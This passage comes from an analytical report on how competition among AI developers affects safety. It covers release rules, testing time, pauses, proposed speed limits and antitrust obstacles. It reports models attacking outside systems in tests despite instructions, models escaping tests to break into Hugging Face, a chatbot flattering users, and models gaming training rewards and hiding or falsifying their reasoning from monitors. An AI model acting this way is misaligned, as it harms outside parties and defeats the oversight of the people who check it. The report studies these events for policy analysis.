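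Asking a model about its intentions may be even less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original attack after adding evidence to Mythos 5's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough evidence, the model usually agreed when asked that an attack would cause harm, but it went on attacking in every run, even with 16 such additions. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A developer that relied on interviews would have thought the model much safer than it was.

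### Whether customers reward better behaviour

Customers can punish only the faults they notice and dislike. The people who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release liked it, and experiments suggest their reaction was typical. In a 2025 study led by Myra Cheng of Stanford University, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

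Velez and colleagues built a covertly persuasive chatbot that argued against its users' opinions, and it had the opposite effect. Customers may therefore be quicker to leave a chatbot that disagrees with them than one that gives them bad advice they enjoy hearing. OpenAI could have tested this with its own records, but it published no figures on ChatGPT use before and after it withdrew the update.

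Businesses have more reason to value reliability, because a faulty system can cost them money. But they don't switch suppliers often. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of teams building products with AI had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. The survey can't show how many switches followed an incident. A business that stays with its supplier may still press it privately to fix a fault.

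Anthropic disclosed its first incidents on 30 July 2026, and AISI reported the GitHub attack five days later. Anthropic's sales from July to September still exceeded its sales for the whole first half of the year, which suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers. However, nobody knows how much it would have earned without the incidents, and many customers had only just heard of them.

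Mowshowitz blamed Anthropic's difficult summer partly on the appeal of OpenAI's Astra. Astra attacked outsiders in 32% of AISI's simulations, while the newest Claude models almost never did. Customers who moved to Astra for its abilities could hardly have taken this into account, because AISI did not publish its comparison until October.

### How far competition was to blame

Proving that competition caused a fault would require knowing what the company would have done without rivals. Nadella's remark shows that he wanted to beat Google, but not that Microsoft would otherwise have tested Bing for longer. OpenAI relied on its users' approval when it released the April update, and a monopoly that wanted to keep its subscribers might have done the same. The October 2025 memo is stronger evidence because it mentions competitive pressure and the safer model's weak appeal together, but it doesn't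 establish that OpenAI released anything less safe as a result.

The Mythos 5 attack took place in a government test, so the pressure to sell could have contributed only earlier, when Anthropic trained the model and decided to release it. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has traced the behaviour to a commercial decision. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause was training that rewarded finishing the task, but say their evidence is indirect. Customers want systems that finish difficult tasks, so competition might encourage such training, just as it might encourage training on approval.

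The famous cases are also a biased sample. Users saw Bing's threats and ChatGPT's flattery and posted them online, and the companies responded within days. Faults that customers cannot see take much longer to find, even when the developer is looking for them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its cyber tests and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. An early version of another Claude model had broken into outside systems in January, about seven months earlier.

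## What developers' safety rules and release decisions show

The leading AI companies have published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or keep training. Each company can rewrite its own rules, so they guarantee little, but they give some idea of what it expects to do under pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written an exception that applies if rivals are careless. A company would not need this exception if it meant to be equally careful whatever its rivals did.

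### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for "Critical" models, so the framework required it to halt development of any such model until it had. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

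OpenAI says it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, according to its announcement of the framework, the company must confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

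Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and a careless rival's safeguards block 50%. Anyone OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI might decide that blocking only 60% would add little danger. It could then meet all four conditions with much weaker safeguards. This reasoning applies better to misuse than to misalignment, because a second misaligned model can add a danger of its own.

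Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the document as vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". It also notes that only the cyberattack category triggers safeguards against misalignment. Poor alignment alone does not hold up a release under these rules, so the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users could have passed without reaching any threshold.

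### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. But in a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

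On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

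Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

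Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation that the argument about competition addresses. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the decision. If they justify going ahead largely by the risk that other companies' models already pose, they also need explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must then describe in its risk report how its protections compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

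The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also conditional. It describes its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether other organisations do the same.

| Rules | What triggers a delay | Who decides | If a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A dangerous ability without adequate safeguards | Company leadership, after advice from senior staff | OpenAI may loosen its requirements on four conditions |
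| Anthropic, October 2024 | A dangerous ability without the required safeguards | Chief executive and safety officer | Anthropic might lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A clear lead, or careful rivals, while its own protections fall short | The same two, plus the board and trust if rivals' risks are a major reason to proceed | Anthropic makes no promise to delay |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A dangerous ability without an adequate safety case | Internal Google councils | Google may not adopt the protections |

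Anthropic's reasoning has some support in Gan's model, where a single lab that slows down achieves only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, though that is still worth having if the danger is large. The second promise resembles the strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model that keeps two companies to a safe pace, with each being careful as long as the other is. But Anthropic asks for strong evidence about every competitor, and if its competitors asked for the same, each company could wait for the others to go first.

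Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Many now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned more, and the policy's changelog records earlier relaxations. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, its first model under that security standard. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Each explanation is plausible, but all these changes made it easier for Anthropic to keep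 releasing models.

### How long companies test

Rules about safeguards also depend on tests that find the danger in time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Some testers had less than a week for o3. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. One tester said it had taken two months to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

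Automation could make up for much of the lost time, but only if it greatly raised the daily chance of exposing a fault. At the 1% chance assumed earlier, six months of testing would find the fault about 84% of the time and six days only 6%. To do as well in six days as in six months, automated tests would need a daily chance of about 26%. They might reach that rate for a known danger that a computer can check for thousands of times an hour, but they are less likely to reach it for a fault nobody has thought to look for, such as the flattery that OpenAI's automated tests missed two weeks after the newspaper's report.

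The Decoder also linked the reports of shorter testing to the new framework, which OpenAI published a few days later. In it, OpenAI says that more frequent releases require tests that can keep up. OpenAI therefore adapted its testing to its faster release schedule.

In the autumn of 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That pace, about one model every twelve days, left Google little time to learn from how one model behaved in use before releasing the next. It doesn't show how long Google tested each model, because Google can test several at once and reuse results for closely related ones.

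### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI committed to slowing the release of its Astra model, which the argument about competition would not have predicted. In July 2026, two other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

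OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) confirms that the slowdown extended to training. The company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced better evidence of alignment. Many other jobs involving Astra stayed paused while engineers moved them to more secure computers.

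OpenAI's new precautions also include automated monitors that watch the models' internal activity and actions during training. The company estimates that these monitors need about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. This is a rare published figure for an alignment tax, which OpenAI chose to accept. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

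OpenAI could not expect its main rival, Anthropic, to slow down with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the field would have to agree on shared standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

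Competition may even have encouraged the pause, since a reckless developer can lose researchers who care about safety. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Freedman also thought that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment.

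The pause was short, and it followed a public hacking incident that would have embarrassed any company. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards before release. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. That restriction limits misuse, but it may not cost OpenAI much money, because the company regards sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. By October, Astra was winning customers from Anthropic. The episode shows that a leading developer will accept a delay of weeks, but it gives little evidence about whether the developer would accept a delay of a year.

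OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while deciding what to do with Astra. The old text required a halt until the company had specified safeguards for a Critical model. Within days, OpenAI specified stricter security for Astra's training, and some of that training continued. The stricter security may have been adequate, but OpenAI made that judgment itself while wanting to release the model. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of every leading training run before continuing it. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was describing how frontier training would resume with stronger defences.

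The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which judges such dangers. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Faster research at Anthropic

Anthropic's new policy had its first serious test in November 2026. The policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and a company can cross it without selling anything. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

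The non-profit evaluator METR examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. METR also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

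Any understatement may have been unintentional, because progress was changing quickly and a company's own estimate could be out of date within months. But Anthropic uses these reports to decide whether it can safely continue, so an error that makes progress look slower also makes continuing look safer. Without METR's access, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's account.

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy would have required it to pause if its models passed a dangerous threshold without the required safeguards. Now passing the threshold makes the models "highly capable" under the policy, so Anthropic must have an outsider review its risk report if the public version leaves out important information. It must delay only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong protections. The first condition is hard to meet because OpenAI and Google are either ahead or close behind,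 and checking the second would require Anthropic to know a great deal about its rivals' unreleased models.

Competition also limited what the public could learn from METR's assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. As a result, readers can't check the part of the assessment that matters most. Anthropic may well be right, though, and publishing the evidence might even have made the race more dangerous.

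### Staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They described models that cheated to earn rewards in training, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing these models said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

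In response, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security.

Two dozen anonymous sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to speak to a journalist. Mills also reports that the companies have so far kept these models from the public, as a careful developer would, but they may go on using the models themselves. One option under discussion is to reserve the most powerful systems for internal work, and an Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Such internal use is still deployment,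 and may put the company further ahead. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Employees can warn others about an unsafe model only if they can safely speak up. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

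The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the messages and the rules. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators uncomfortable things. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models from inside the company. The arrangement includes a procedure for discussions with employees, which may give staff a safer way to raise concerns.

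### The dispute over whether Anthropic is safe

The Center for AI Safety, which published Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of AI risks, organised a statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories are safety researchers and others want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

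Anthropic and its critics agree on many of the facts, since Anthropic describes using AI to improve AI in its prospectus and explains in its policy why it will no longer promise to stop unilaterally. They disagree about whether the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. Anthropic defends staying there with the same argument it gave for dropping the commitment. Its critics can answer that its presence makes the others hurry, and that every developer can use the same excuse.

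### What a company would have done without rivals

Suppose a safety team asks for twelve weeks to test a model and its managers allow four. An outsider usually sees only the release date. An evaluator inside the company might also see the request, the refusal, and perhaps an email that mentions a rival's launch. Even this evidence would not show how much the rival mattered, because managers with no competitors might still have allowed only six weeks.

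A record of many such decisions would be more informative. If a company regularly tested for longer when it was well ahead, and cut testing short when a rival was about to launch, competition would be the likely explanation. To check this, evaluators would need to know how much time testers requested before each release, how much they got, and what the company knew at the time about its rivals' plans.

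## Attempts by competitors to slow down together

If competition makes AI companies take risks they would rather avoid, each company should want limits that bind all of them but have trouble keeping limits that bind it alone. In autumn 2026, the heads of the leading American developers called for a slowdown, signed a safety accord at the White House and continued to release stronger models. Customers sued several of the companies for colluding.

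A company's call for common limits is weak evidence by itself that it wants to slow down, because a company that only wanted to hold back smaller rivals would also ask for rules that bind everyone. What each company proposed and what it was willing to give up are more informative.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of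 damage.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. Now he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and training.
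2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did, but not to a limit on speed, which Amodei said required the whole industry. This fits the argument about competition, since evaluators slow a company much less than a limit does. But beginning with evaluators also makes practical sense, because companies can't keep an agreement on speed unless somebody can check that they are.

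Within a day, leaders of OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed with Amodei, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Sam Altman also said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. AI companies' share prices fell that week. Connor Martin, the expert interviewed in the article, considers the market's reaction a strong incentive not to slow down.

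Martin says the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, that assurance would not help, because each company would do better by racing even if it knew its rival would slow down. Only a penalty could stop it. If the companies need only an assurance, they are closer to the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a company is willing to pace itself as long as its rival does. Inspections and open discussion might then be enough. The chief executives' statements can't show which situation the companies are in, because a company that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to promise restraint.

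### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit supply, because customers then pay more or get less. Suppose three developers agree to delay a new model by two months, and the model would have saved 10 million subscribers $5 a month each. The agreement would cost those subscribers $100 million, and companies that cared only about profit could sign the same one.

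Concern for safety is not usually a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court replied that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law. An AI company that said competition was forcing it to cut corners would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

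Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Companies can lawfully act alike if each decides independently, so the subscribers will probably need to show more than similar public statements.

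The Associated Press also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right that a company can test its models for longer or publish safety research without permission. But Amodei's request also has a sound basis, because rivals that agree to delay their next training runs risk breaking antitrust law.

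Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). The danger of an exemption is that companies could discuss prices and launch dates while claiming to discuss safety. Guidance could explain which kinds of talks regulators would not challenge, but it would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers in the September case, from suing.

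US law lets competitors lobby together for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. A company that wants a common limit on the pace of AI development therefore takes much less legal risk by asking Congress for one than by arranging it with its rivals. This gives companies a legal reason to call for regulation, in addition to any commercial or ethical reasons.

### The White House accord

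On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies' signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nvidia makes the chips that the others use, so it has more to gain from a race than from a slowdown.

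Under the accord, companies that train and deploy leading models should set up four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

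A company could do all this and still train its next model as fast as possible, because the accord doesn't limit speed. It also has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that laws might eventually follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said it meant that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

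Audits without penalties may have little effect. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An AI evaluator can publish a critical report, but the company can carry on anyway. The report can still embarrass a company that is trying to attract researchers and investors.

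On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Basu writes that it was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. By mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), and Anthropic was selling shares to the public. None of this broke the accord, and the companies had probably begun work on some of these models before September. But two months after their leaders agreed on the need to slow down, the companies had still not set a common limit.

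### A delayed training run and a 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

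Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also chose to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

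Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using the model in research to make later ones more capable. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The effect of this wait depends on how fast AI is improving itself. Suppose a new model does research twice as fast as the old one and would normally take 90 days to help produce its successor. During the wait, the old model does in 14 days what the new one could have done in 7. The successor arrives after 97 days, a delay of about 8%. If AI had already shortened the normal time to 20 days, the same wait would extend it to 27 days, a delay of 35%. The limit slows Anthropic only a little at present, but would slow it much more if self-improvement accelerated.

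These limits count against the claim that no company will slow down alone. They could also cause Anthropic to fall behind its competitors, because its lead was small. Earlier in November, Mowshowitz had described OpenAI's newest model as equal to Anthropic's on one broad index of ability and only slightly behind on another. But Anthropic can drop either limit at any time, and in February it dropped its commitment to pause. It also announced the 14-day wait only days before the end of the period considered here.

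OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz. In an earlier blueprint for federal law, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should decide how fast AI advances, rather than any single lab or company. That position is consistent with wanting a common rule, but it also suits a company that doesn't want to slow down until a law exists.

### Whether competition can raise standards

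Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

It seems plausible that rivals would copy practices that recruits can see and that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. They are less likely to copy a long delay, because they would lose time as well. Amodei acknowledges that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom. He adds that his approach works best for the company in the lead, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

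Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superhuman AI as well as to be careful. He considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, so he thinks the added caution doesn't make up for the added racing. Amodei's only direct evidence is his own experience with recruits, which doesn't show how much the copied practices reduced the danger or how much Anthropic's success sped up its rivals.

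### Government control of releases

A government could take the decision away from companies, as the US government had already done once, in June. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Both models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

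The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the administration finished its framework in early August but reportedly chose not to publish it. The think tank calls the forced withdrawal unprecedented and argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests.

A 30-day review for every company would remove part of the pressure to hurry, because a company could spend that time testing its model without losing customers to a rival that skipped the tests. If officials instead withdraw one company's models while its rivals keep selling theirs, that company loses business to competitors whose models may be no safer, and the others learn that they need to stay on good terms with the government. If officials can choose which company to stop under rules that aren't public, companies may start competing for political favour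 as well as for customers.

Controls on releases also don't restrict how companies use models internally unless the rules cover internal use. According to Fortune (2026), the framework might cover it, because companies would reportedly have to limit their own employees' access to a model during the review.

European legislators have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 and August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties mainly concern uses of AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices, so the original dates would have done little to slow the training of leading models. But the delay shows that a company can't rely on a law to bind its competitors on schedule.

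### Which part of the pressure each measure removes

| Measure | Pressure it could remove | Pressure it leaves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | The gain from secretly skipping safety checks | The reward for finishing first | Voluntary under the White House accord |
| Binding limits on speed | The loss of position from waiting | Competition from anyone the limits do not bind | Proposed by Amodei, but not law |
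| Disclosure of internal capabilities | Fear of a rival's hidden lead | The urge to catch a rival whose lead is real | Partial, through evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Government control of releases | The gain from launching early | The gain from using better models internally, unless the rules cover it | Unpublished framework, officially voluntary |

Only a binding limit on speed directly removes the penalty for waiting, but it depends on some of the other measures. Regulators could not enforce the 14-day wait, for example, without knowing when a company finished training a model and what its researchers then used it for. Audits can provide that information, but Gan's model suggests that more auditing would not end the race by itself.

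According to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's blueprint lists obligations that must be met in sequence but leaves out their prerequisites. The third-party audits and the tests for severe risks both depend on those prerequisites. A company could therefore support a demanding audit system knowing that nobody will be able to operate it for some time.

### Whether restraint protects the leaders

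In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell its shares. He doesn't think an industry should regulate itself, even if its leaders are sincere. He writes in his newsletter that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not enough to delay the share sale. Selling shares adds investors who expect the company to grow, though it doesn't itself train a more dangerous model.

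Safety rules can favour large companies because many of the costs are the same for everyone. An audit costing $20 million a year would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the sales of a start-up that takes in $100 million. Fortune reports that some makers of open-weight models also fear customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval, because nobody knows whether open models can go through the review at all.

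Who benefits from a speed limit depends on its design. If it applies only to the most advanced models, it mainly restricts the leaders, and a company six months behind can keep its normal pace and catch up. A limit that slows everyone by the same amount helps the leaders stay ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage would make developers more willing to accept a limit, but one would also expect a leading company to want such an arrangement.

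The charge of self-interest is a good reason to examine the details of a rule and to let someone other than the companies write it, but it does not show that the rule is unnecessary. Karpf himself objects to leaving restraint to the industry and does not defend the present race.

### Rivals outside any agreement

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and developers anywhere can build on open-weight models they have already downloaded. If the best model from outside the agreement were nine months behind the American leaders, a six-week delay would cut their lead to seven and a half months. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would eliminate the lead unless foreign developers also slowed down.

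If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down a little too, even without an agreement, if they make progress partly by copying American models. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. However, governments can't use a hotline to verify a limit on training, and chip controls may become less effective as foreign companies learn to make their own chips.

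A slowdown can still help when some rivals stay outside the agreement, but they limit what it can achieve. If the most capable system anywhere creates most of the danger, slowing the leaders in the example by nine months delays that danger by nine months, even if nobody else slows down. If the leaders held back any longer, a less careful developer would overtake them, and they would be under great pressure to start racing again.

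### How much speed the companies have given up

By early December, the leading companies had jointly agreed to audits and meetings, neither of which requires them to slow down. The clearest slowdowns, OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's six-week delay, came from companies acting alone. Competition has therefore not made it impossible for a company to slow down alone, but so far these slowdowns have lasted only weeks, and Amodei thinks the work needs an extra year or two.

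The reason the companies have no common limit is less clear. They may be unwilling to give up speed, or they may fear another lawsuit. A court ruling or clear guidance from regulators would help distinguish these explanations. If the companies could legally make an agreement and still did not, fear of prosecution would no longer be a good explanation. Until then, OpenAI and Google could each adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait independently, without making any commitments.

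## Competition and safety in other industries

Competition has not made every potentially deadly product more dangerous. Flying became far safer while airlines competed. But in New York, garages that tested vehicle emissions passed more polluting cars where they had more rivals. The effect of competition seems to depend largely on who suffers from a fault and whether anyone can see it.

### Lenient emissions tests in New York

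*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million computerised emissions tests from 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. Drivers wanted to pass, and those whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. A station that lost a customer also lost their repair work, which came to more than $2,000 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee.

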